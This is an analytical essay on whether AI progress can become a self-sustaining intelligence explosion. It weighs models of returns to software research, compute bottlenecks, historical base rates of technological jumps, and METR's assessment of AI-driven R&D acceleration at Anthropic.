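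Tadepalli's estimate for capability starts with METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. An earlier analysis attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to computing power. Tadepalli then uses the spread in how long skilled people take on 96 of METR's test tasks to infer that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. These figures put capability returns at 3.45, far above the threshold.

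The comfortable margin depends on those 96 tasks resembling the work of an AI laboratory. METR uses them to test models, and they may not match the mix of tasks in a researcher's week. Anthropic has a better list, which sorts its model research into 378 categories and rates how far AI has automated each, but the company published only the totals. The method also assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer, so it treats a short task as easy even if the task needs unusual judgement.

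Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges in the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Only capability was fast enough in 37%, only efficiency in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli points out that the 49% depends on ranges chosen to cover existing studies of past AI development, so it is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, which is a sturdier result.

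The growth of efficiency matters most because its estimated return is so close to 1 and the sources disagree about that growth by a factor of ten. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the simulated explosion happens, while knowing all five other inputs together would remove 24%. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth exploded, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. A more precise estimate of how fast time horizons grow would barely reduce the uncertainty, although time horizons get far more public attention.

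### What is one more point of ability worth?

Cunningham and colleagues approach the loop through something a laboratory could check on its own staff, which is how much more research gets done when the available model becomes slightly better. Their loop strength is the product of three terms:

1. how much software efficiency responds to research effort, which is similar to r
2. how much research effort responds to AI ability
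3. how much AI ability responds to software efficiency

They put the first term at about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling every year. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They have almost no direct evidence for the second term, so they calculate how large it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. Each extra ECI point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. At that rate, 4.5 points roughly double research effort, which is enough to produce the next doubling of efficiency. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models had made its research 15% more productive.

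The available evidence suggests a smaller effect. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic staff later reported a fourfold gain in their own productivity, which is a compound gain of 9% per point over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and conclude that the loop was too weak to sustain itself over this period.

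Other productivity figures make the loop look weaker still. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of individual Anthropic researchers, which would put the figure above 4%. These figures probably all overstate the effect on research as a whole, since a researcher who works twice as fast still shares the same computing power with colleagues.

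An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If researchers became twice as productive over the first twelve points and twice as productive again over the last four, the average would still be 9% a point, but the last four points would each have added 19%, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be rising. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) calls the calibration a loose first draft and says the link from ability to the rate of algorithmic progress is the most uncertain one. It adds that nobody can rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

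Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he argues that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He ties his chart of loop strength to the model of Cunningham and colleagues, but their own figures of 9% and 15% imply a shortfall of only about 1.7 times. With the other terms unchanged, their formula gives a shortfall of 5 to 10 times only if each ECI point adds just 1.5% to 3% to research productivity. Researchers would then be about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive as they were 16 points earlier. That is close to the lower end of METR's survey, and well below both Kwa's estimate and what Anthropic's staff reported.

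So the size of the gap depends heavily on whose account of productivity one believes. Naam also argues that impressive AI results come with sharply diminishing returns, that sustaining the current pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown. These points fit the models well, because in all of them the loop has to overcome the growing difficulty of research before it can speed up progress. Naam still expects very rapid progress and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

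Naam also doubts that a fully autonomous loop would run away, but the step from today's loop to that one is the weak point in the argument. Productivity surveys measure AI that helps people with part of their work. In Tadepalli's model, automating 90% of research tasks instead of half raises the ceiling on research more than sixtyfold, so a loop can be weak while people still do many essential tasks and become much stronger as few remain. This isn't evidence that the loop will strengthen, but it makes a measurement from 2025 or 2026 a poor guide to the later stage.

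Noah Smith, the economics writer who published the essay on his blog, replied in a preface that the case rests on many assumptions and that people will have to wait and see. He also doubted that the dispute matters much in practice, because he expects AI to become strongly superhuman in most respects with or without an explosion.

A loop that passes the threshold may also fall back below it. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system that depends on two algorithms, only one of which AI can improve. If both use the same amount of computing power, reducing one algorithm's use to zero only doubles overall efficiency, and any further gains have to come from the other. Some improvements also have a low limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as efficient. AI may help most where checking its own work takes few resources, such as in making models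 run faster, and least in designing new architectures, where each check takes many.

The resulting acceleration could be real but narrow, because the loop requires only the abilities that feed back into AI research. AI might become much better at mathematics, coding and the kinds of optimisation that improve AI software, while improving slowly at work where success is hard to verify.

### Can researchers replace experiments?

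The most serious objection to an explosion on fixed hardware is that computing power for experiments would be scarce. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went into final training runs.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, every unit of research needs a fixed amount of both labour and computing power. Below 1, the two are complements, and more labour eventually stops helping. Above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of computing power. The table shows the factor by which research output grows as labour increases, assuming that computing power stays fixed and the two inputs start out equally important.

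| Elasticity | 2 times the labour | 100 times | 10,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 5.3 | 10.9 | 16 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 2 | 1.46 | 30 | 2,550 | no limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power is below 1, adding labour alone cannot speed up research indefinitely, but the limit can be high. At an elasticity of 0.8, research could still become up to 16 times faster with fixed computing power, enough to change the world considerably before the bottleneck stopped further acceleration.

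Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the laboratories respond when wages change relative to the price of computing power. If laboratories readily buy more of whichever input has become cheaper, the two are probably good substitutes. Labour and computing power came out as substitutes in one version of the model, but as close to perfect complements in another that allows for the growing size of leading AI models.

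The two versions differ in what they count as an experiment. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, a fixed stock of chips can run more useful experiments as software becomes more efficient. If they have to test ideas near the size of the largest models, each experiment needs more computing power as those models grow, and even a fast-growing stock of chips may not run more experiments. Better researchers could reduce the problem by choosing experiments more carefully and abandoning bad ones early, but they could not eliminate it if some effects appear only at full scale.

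There is evidence that some algorithmic improvements help only models trained with a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues discuss research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which found that algorithmic progress in pretraining made small models about 1.5 times as efficient each year and frontier models about 2.5 times as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues also give an extreme case in which ability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute. With 10 units of compute, raising algorithmic quality from 5 to 10 doubles ability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 has no effect unless training compute also increases.

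This would be a limit on training, separate from the shortage of experiments, and even unlimited research labour would not remove it. But the history has another explanation. Laboratories expected to have more computing power every year, so they had good reason to look for methods that work at large scale. If their supply of chips stopped growing, they might look for different methods and find them.

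Cunningham and colleagues propose a direct test in which a laboratory gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of research labour and computing power and compares their progress. This would be expensive, so they suggest two cheaper versions. One replaces the additional human labour with AI labour. The other is a survey asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice as much of both.

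The table suggests that the AI version would be more informative as well as cheaper. With twice the labour, output rises by 33% if the elasticity is 0.5 and by 46% if it is 2, a difference that ordinary variation between teams could easily hide. With 100 times the labour, output would rise about twofold if the elasticity is 0.5 and about thirtyfold if it is 2. A laboratory may be able to provide an increase that large with AI agents, though not with people. The trial would have to run long enough for teams to reorganise around their new resources, and include ideas that they could check only on large models.

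Hardware need not stay fixed. Better AI earns more revenue and attracts more investment, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop adds to the software loop, so together they could sustain an acceleration that neither could alone. However, they expect the economic loop to be slower and have not yet estimated its strength.

### What drives the gaps between the estimates

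Most central estimates of the returns to software research are slightly above 1, and none is far below, so the conclusion is unusually sensitive to how researchers measure software efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues used a growth rate of 3x a year, but list other published estimates from 1.5x to 10x. Putting these into their formula, with everything else unchanged, gives very different thresholds.

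| Efficiency gain per year | What the estimate covers | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining of small models | 42% |
| 2.5 times | Pretraining at frontier scale | 18% |
| 3 times | Pretraining | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All stages of development | 13% |
| 10 times | All stages of development | 7% |

The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported would already be enough for a self-sustaining loop under the highest estimate, but would be far too small under the lowest.

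The treatment of computing power can change the result just as easily. Tadepalli measures research effort by staff numbers alone and leaves out bottlenecks in experiments and training. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If the stock of chips for experiments grew as fast and counted for half of research effort, efficiency returns would fall from 1.07 to about 0.9. The simulations also leave out generation time, so given Ord's result, even returns above 1 would not guarantee an asymptote.

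The largest disagreement is between Eth and Davidson, who are optimistic about the loop, and Naam, who is sceptical. It comes mainly from how much research each side assumes AI can do. Eth and Davidson suppose that AI has replaced all human researchers, so any gain in efficiency enlarges the whole workforce. A calculation from current productivity counts only the help AI gives people who still do much of the work themselves. Both could be right about the stage they describe. The transition between those stages depends on how quickly the share of research that only humans can do shrinks, and how much the remaining share slows the rest.

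Laboratories already have much of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running models, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. The starting share is unknown, however, so the current share could still be small.

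## How can a jump be told from a smooth curve?

The models of the loop allow both a sudden jump and steady growth, so it helps to know how often earlier technologies jumped. AI Impacts tried to count those jumps, and its count gives forecasters a starting estimate for AI before they consider what might make AI different.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) measures jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate. The size of a jump is the gain over the previous record divided by that rate, minus the time that passed between the two records. *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives the example of suspension bridges. Between 1826 and 1929 the longest span grew from 176 to 564 metres, or about 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres. That gain would have taken over 130 years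 at the old rate but took two, so the bridge was a discontinuity of about 130 years.

AI Impacts classes a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years as moderate and a longer one as large. It also judges whether each discontinuity is "robust", meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough to put the new point well outside any plausible continuation. If the record is noisy or patchy, even a point a century ahead of the best guess may be very weak evidence of a jump.

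### What the survey found

The researchers examined 38 trends in 21 areas of technology. Twenty had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate, 15 had a large one, and 12 had one that was both large and robust. Only ten events produced all the large, robust jumps. Because the researchers chose trends they suspected had jumps, 12 out of 38 is closer to an upper limit than an estimate of how common such trends are in technology generally.

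Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a jump. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT, but the size of even this jump depends on the measure, as it does for several other events in the survey.

| Event | Measure that jumped | Size of jump | Another way to measure it |
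|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 years | Explosive power per dollar: no clear gain |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message | About 2,100 years | Messages above roughly 1,400 words: a ship was faster |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | About 350 years | Aircraft speed records: no ten-year jump until 1956 |
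| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Ship size, against an exponential trend | About 400 years | Ship size, against a hyperbolic trend: 11 to 13 years |

The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, notes that the size of British warships had been following a hyperbola with an asymptote in the late 1860s, so anyone who extended the curve would have expected enormous ships around then. But the *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for four decades.

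Two of the 38 trends concerned AI, and neither had a ten-year discontinuity. Chess programs improved so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out on the chart. AlexNet, the neural network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend, but the contest had just two years of earlier results for comparison.

Averaged over the trends, a large and robust jump occurred about once every thousand years, which would mean a 1% chance per decade. That rate is probably too low for a modern technology, since most of the discontinuities came after 1800 and the average includes long early periods with poor records. Though rare, such jumps account for about 14% of total progress in an average trend.

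Trends in product features, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building, had 4.6 discontinuities per trend, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. Builders often have little reason to maximize a single feature, so one ambitious customer can beat the old record by a wide margin. AI companies compete directly on how useful their models are, which may make large jumps less likely. Grace raises the possibility that effort smooths a trend but had not tested it.

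Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with a change of pace. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987 a new compound raised it by as much as 140 years of progress at that rate, and afterwards it rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. If this pattern holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, though Grace describes the finding as a quick observation that needs checking.

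### Is human-level AI a special case?

A low base rate would matter less if AI differed from ships and bridges in some relevant way. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews the arguments that it does and finds none convincing, but calls the question open.

The most familiar reason to expect a jump is the comparison between humans and other great apes, which *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quantifies. The steps from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and from chimpanzee to human each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to mathematics and spacecraft. That second step took about 7 million of the 500 million years since complex animals appeared. If AI research, which began in the mid-1950s, moved through the same stages at the same relative speed, an admittedly forced assumption, AI would go from chimpanzee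 level to human level in about a year.

AI Impacts agrees with Christiano that evolution was not selecting for such abilities, and adds that humans may owe their success more to group intelligence, which language made possible, than to individual intelligence. If so, much of the leap came from pooling knowledge, and language models already learn from that shared knowledge. Yudkowsky answers that brains selected for chipping hand axes and outwitting neighbours proved general enough to design nuclear plants. He concedes that the curve should look somewhat different when developers are aiming for generality.

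Another argument is that intelligence may depend on one simple idea, so whoever finds it gets nearly everything at once. AI Impacts answers that people have invented many simple things and few caused jumps. Others point out that a developer with one human-level system can run a huge number of copies. But that is true of all software, and a new audio player causes no upheaval because it replaces one that was only slightly worse. Copying would amplify an existing jump, but it is hard to see how it could cause one.

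Smooth technical progress could also produce a jump in value by crossing a threshold, as when slightly better boats can suddenly reach the next island. AI Impacts argues that people will spend more to reach such a threshold early, which largely prevents a jump in value for money. Suppose a gun that fires at just over 500 metres a second is worth a hundred times as much as one that fires just below that speed. Manufacturers will then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed early. The speed of guns may jump, but the buyer pays a much higher price for a much better gun, so value for money hardly changes. Nuclear weapons fit this account, since they jumped in power per kilogram but not clearly in power per dollar. The argument assumes that people see the threshold coming and know roughly how to reach it.

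AI Impacts observed that feedback loops like this one are common and very rarely come to dominate anything, but said it could change its mind if quantitative models pointed to very fast growth. Researchers have since built such models, and most of their central estimates are close to the dividing line.

The estimated base rate of jumps has also risen. When AI Impacts wrote its review, it had verified about five jumps of more than ten years' progress and called the rate for large ones extremely low. After the larger survey, Grace wrote that they were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common".

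### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson argued for gradual change in the 2008 debate, but he reads economic history as a series of rare breaks. Hanson (1998), *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fits a handful of exponential curves to two million years of estimated world output. According to his IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, output doubled roughly every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. Farming made growth roughly 250 times faster, and industry made it roughly another 60 times faster. Each transition took less time than output had previously taken to double.

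Even inventions as important as writing and computers, which came between the switches, did not change the growth rate. Hanson suggests that a new mode begins as a small part of the economy that is already growing at its own high rate, and that total growth speeds up only when this part becomes large. For instance, the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750. World output took around a century to double in 1750, so an observer who looked only at total output would have missed this faster growth.

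A switch can be sharp or gradual. If x is output from the old mode and y is output from the new one, Hanson combines them as

total output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When *a* is 1, the two add up. A larger *a* makes the switch more abrupt, and an *a* close to zero spreads it over a long period. The best-fitting value is 2.4 for the switch to farming and 0.094 for the switch to industry. Hanson explains the difference by arguing that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, whereas industry and farming helped each other. By the same logic, AI that replaces workers would bring a sharper change than AI that assists them, although two past transitions are weak evidence.

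If another switch followed the pattern, the world economy would soon double every week or month. Even if the switch were as gradual, in relative terms, as the Industrial Revolution, output would be doubling annually within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth. Hanson expects this to happen across a whole economy of machine workers, and he thinks it unlikely that one machine will improve itself unnoticed and take over.

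His evidence is suggestive at best. A sum of four exponentials fits the data with an average error of 1.8%, against 10% for a single hyperbola. But the sum has eight adjustable numbers and the hyperbola only two or three, so a better fit is expected. One of the four exponentials has no obvious historical meaning and seems only to smooth the change to industry. The data for the time before 10,000 BC amount to two population estimates, and almost any curve could be drawn through them.

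*A note on historical economic growth* explains that the same record can be read as continuous acceleration. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reads it this way, saying that the economy has on average doubled faster as it has grown, and that the latest doubling took only 19 years, from 2000 to 2019. On this reading, the Industrial Revolution was a steep part of one long curve. The distant past cannot settle which reading is right, but the recent past favours Hanson's, since growth was fairly steady from 1950 to 2003, while the best-fitting hyperbola reached infinity in 2004.

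### A jump of four months

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after releasing Claude Opus 4.6. In the system card, a document about the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic plotted its models on an internal version of the ECI, whose scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's public ones. Estimated by eye from the chart, the scores are about 153 for Opus 4.6 and about 161 for Mythos Preview. The earlier trend was about 15.7 points a year, so a gain of 8 points would have taken about six months at that rate. It took two, which puts Mythos Preview roughly four months ahead of the trend.

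This estimate is fragile because a one-point error in the gap would change it by about three weeks, and announcing the model a month later would have cut the lead to three months. Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a slightly flatter trend of 13.6 points a year, a lead of five months.

A four-month lead is far too small to count as a discontinuity in AI Impacts' survey. A ten-year discontinuity would have required a gain of about 160 points in those two months. But AI Impacts set its thresholds for technologies with records going back centuries, and large language models have existed for less than ten years. Even a four-month lead could matter a great deal to a competitor.

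One high point is also not enough to tell a one-off jump from the start of a faster trend. When Anthropic fitted a line that could bend at Opus 4.6, the slope after the bend was more than four times the slope before it, but that estimate was based on very little data. Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after the Mythos announcement, was almost exactly on the old line. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that Mythos Preview was ahead because it was larger. That seems the better explanation, though a smaller model released so soon afterwards is only weak evidence about whether progress at the frontier had sped up.

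### The trouble with the vertical axis

The choice of vertical axis still matters when jumps are expressed in years, because somebody has to extend the old trend and the axis affects which extension looks natural. For example, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, reaching 72.9 after six years and 218.7 after seven.

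On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, this is a straight line, and the seventh year brings exactly one year of progress. On an ordinary axis, a forecaster might use the average gain over the first six years, about 12 points a year. At that rate, the 146 points added in the seventh year represent 12 years of progress. The seventh year, when the system overtakes nearly every human, is therefore an 11-year discontinuity and the first in the series to pass AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

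Any rising series can look smooth on a suitable axis. Plotting each record at a height equal to its date turns even the history of explosives into a straight line. But nobody could have drawn that axis before the first atomic bomb in 1945, so it would have been useless for forecasting. A fair test requires fixing the axis and the form of the trend before the new point arrives.

There may be no correct axis for plotting AI capability. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that ability has no natural unit. Unlike a degree Celsius, a point on a mathematics test does not represent the same amount everywhere on the scale. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 is probably better at mathematics than someone who scores 4, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better. In Lewis's view, AI benchmarks can likewise show which model is ahead, but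 not by how much.

The ECI has this problem too. Epoch AI converts benchmark scores into ability with an S-shaped curve, whose shape determines how far apart two models are. On a typical benchmark, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of ability, and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. Epoch AI chose the curve because it is the conventional one, but others fit the data about equally well. Using one of those would leave the broad picture much the same but could change the distance between two neighbouring models, and the Mythos calculation depends on that distance.

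Time horizons are measured in minutes, which are real units, but ability may not be proportional to them. Opus 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 has one of 719. If ability were proportional to the horizon, the step between these two versions would be larger than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Lewis admits that this comparison may be unfair, since measurements of such long horizons are very uncertain and the step is much smaller at an 80% success rate.

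He suspects that the exponential trend comes partly from the human completion times used to measure it. The time a person needs tends to grow exponentially as a task gets harder. METR's own engineers were also about ten times as fast as outsiders at tasks from METR's codebase, which few people would take to mean that they were ten times as able. On a logarithmic axis, the time horizon rises much as the ECI does, so the same data can look like a gentle line or an alarming curve depending on the axis. Even the bend that both measures show in 2024 could come from a change in the tests.

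Part of this criticism does not apply to the four-month lead. Changing the axis does not change the date when the old trend would have reached Mythos Preview's score, as long as one redraws the trend along with the points. The lead still depends on the ECI trend continuing in a straight line, and on the ECI tracking something worth measuring.

### Thresholds

Some events do not depend on the choice of axis. The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic took place in 1919, however one plots aircraft performance. Lewis recommends arguing about specifics for this reason. Someone who wants to know whether AI is a major cybersecurity risk can look at incidents and insurance premiums, and people can care whether unemployment doubles without having a theory of intelligence.

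A threshold can also turn smooth progress into sudden change. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps that must all succeed, and a system's error rate per step falls along a smooth exponential, tenfold every year. At 99% reliability per step, the system completes the whole task 0.004% of the time. A year later, at 99.9%, it succeeds 37% of the time, and a year after that, at 99.99%, it succeeds 90% of the time.

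The world as a whole will notice a break only if AI crosses many thresholds close together. AI Impacts doubts that "competing with humans" is a single threshold, because people differ in skill and machines overtake them at different tasks at different times. Hanson describes how the thresholds could still cluster, imagining tasks as a landscape, with the ones people do best on the highest ground, and machines as a rising sea. If much human work lies on a plateau, a small further rise floods it all. He expected such a plateau if the cheapest smart machines were copies of human brains, whose strengths would match those of people. Current AI systems have very uneven abilities compared with people, so they are less likely to overtake people at many tasks at once, unless one missing ability, such as reliability over long tasks, is keeping them from doing many kinds of work.

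Thresholds can sometimes be predicted. Grace notes that the Wright brothers' first aeroplane was already about as fast as an ocean liner but could fly only a few hundred feet. Aircraft then became faster every year, but this didn't affect the transatlantic record until their range reached about 1,600 miles, when the accumulated gains in speed showed up all at once. Intercontinental missiles were even more predictable, because an unpowered projectile has to travel at around 7,000 knots to cross the ocean. Someone in the 1950s could have foreseen the jump in the record for delivering a weapon by following rocket speeds, but not by following the record alone.

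## Has AI progress sped up, and is AI the cause?

Public benchmarks show that AI progress sped up in late 2024, when companies began releasing reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. AI systems were probably still too weak as research assistants to have caused the change. There are also signs of a second speed-up from late 2025, which AI's contribution to research might explain. This second speed-up is harder to establish because most of the evidence comes from inside one company.

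### The break in 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests how well eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, predict four measures of AI ability. It fits each curve to the early data, checks the curve's predictions for the following months, then adds another data point and repeats. This is a stricter test than checking which curve best fits the known points, since a flexible curve can fit those closely without predicting later ones.

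Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index built from mathematics benchmarks. The best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But on individual measures, several other accelerating curves did about as well, so it was unclear from the data whether progress had moved to a new steady pace or was still accelerating.

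The fourth measure, an index built from the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change in pace would be hard to detect. The three measures that accelerated all emphasize programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI warns that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

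According to Epoch AI, the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year on the ECI since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The frontier stood at 162.5 in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, five points above the previous record, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it a few days later. Extending the post-2024 trend to November gives about 168, so the frontier was roughly six points, or five months, ahead of the trend. Scores this high are uncertain by about three points in either direction, so the lead is probably real but its size is not well known.

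The speed-up that came with reasoning models could be partly temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's revised test, puts growth in the time horizon at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The reason is that reinforcement learning began with a small share of computing power. A company that raises that share from 1% to 50% gets fifty times as much reinforcement learning from the same chips, but only once. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the company's total computing power.

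### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of the second speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

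METR saw scores for unreleased Anthropic models but did not ask to try the models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the scores were useful partly because they came with the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees. Someone who follows only public launches may see the previous generation while its successor is already in use for research.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The team based this judgement on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table gives the main figures as Bot Mutiny and Brinsa report them.

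| Estimate | Speed-up | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 to 3 plausible) | Benchmarks, interviews and evidence the public cannot see |
| Main analysis of the AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones |
| Other ways of analysing the AECI | 1.1 to 2.9 | Different assumptions, for example about how task difficulty varies |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | The same index with other companies' models added |
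| One of Anthropic's leading indicators | 1.97 | METR's calculation from a private company report |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty because, according to Brinsa, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the choice of which models to include. Most of the alternative analyses that gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9 fitted the data about equally well.

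Bot Mutiny offers two possible explanations for the 1.4 for all developers. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Because the estimate is a ratio, a slow period before late 2025 could also have exaggerated the rise. If the earlier pace had been 18 points a year instead of 15, a current pace of 29 would be a speed-up of 1.6 instead of 1.9.

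METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It judged that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If so, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old pace. The 80% figure is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. Brinsa reports that one researcher described trying many ideas that people used to skip because each took a day or two to implement. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

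Outsiders can't check the 80% figure or much of the case for a doubling. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR writes that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and improving its models' abilities before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

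There are still some reasons to trust METR's judgement. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and said where a redaction mattered. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But METR still depends on companies for access, and acknowledges that it could lose some of it by criticising redactions.

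The exact figure matters because Anthropic has a threshold near it. Under the company's safety policy, progress counts as dramatically accelerated when it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Its private estimate was just below two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe but says they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Whether the figure is slightly under or slightly over two tells us very little about the technology, because the uncertainty ranges from 1.3 to 3.

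### A late arrival?

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation for Anthropic's speed-up in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, by separating the ECI record by company. The 2024 break came mostly from OpenAI, whose models began improving about twice as fast and led the field for a while, so the OpenAI trend nearly matched the frontier trend. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Each company's pace has therefore doubled once, and the field as a whole is not moving at four times its original pace. Anthropic might simply have begun training reasoning models on a large scale a year later than OpenAI.

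The growth rate of a combined figure can rise even when the growth rates of its parts do not. Todd describes this effect in revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. The leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it.

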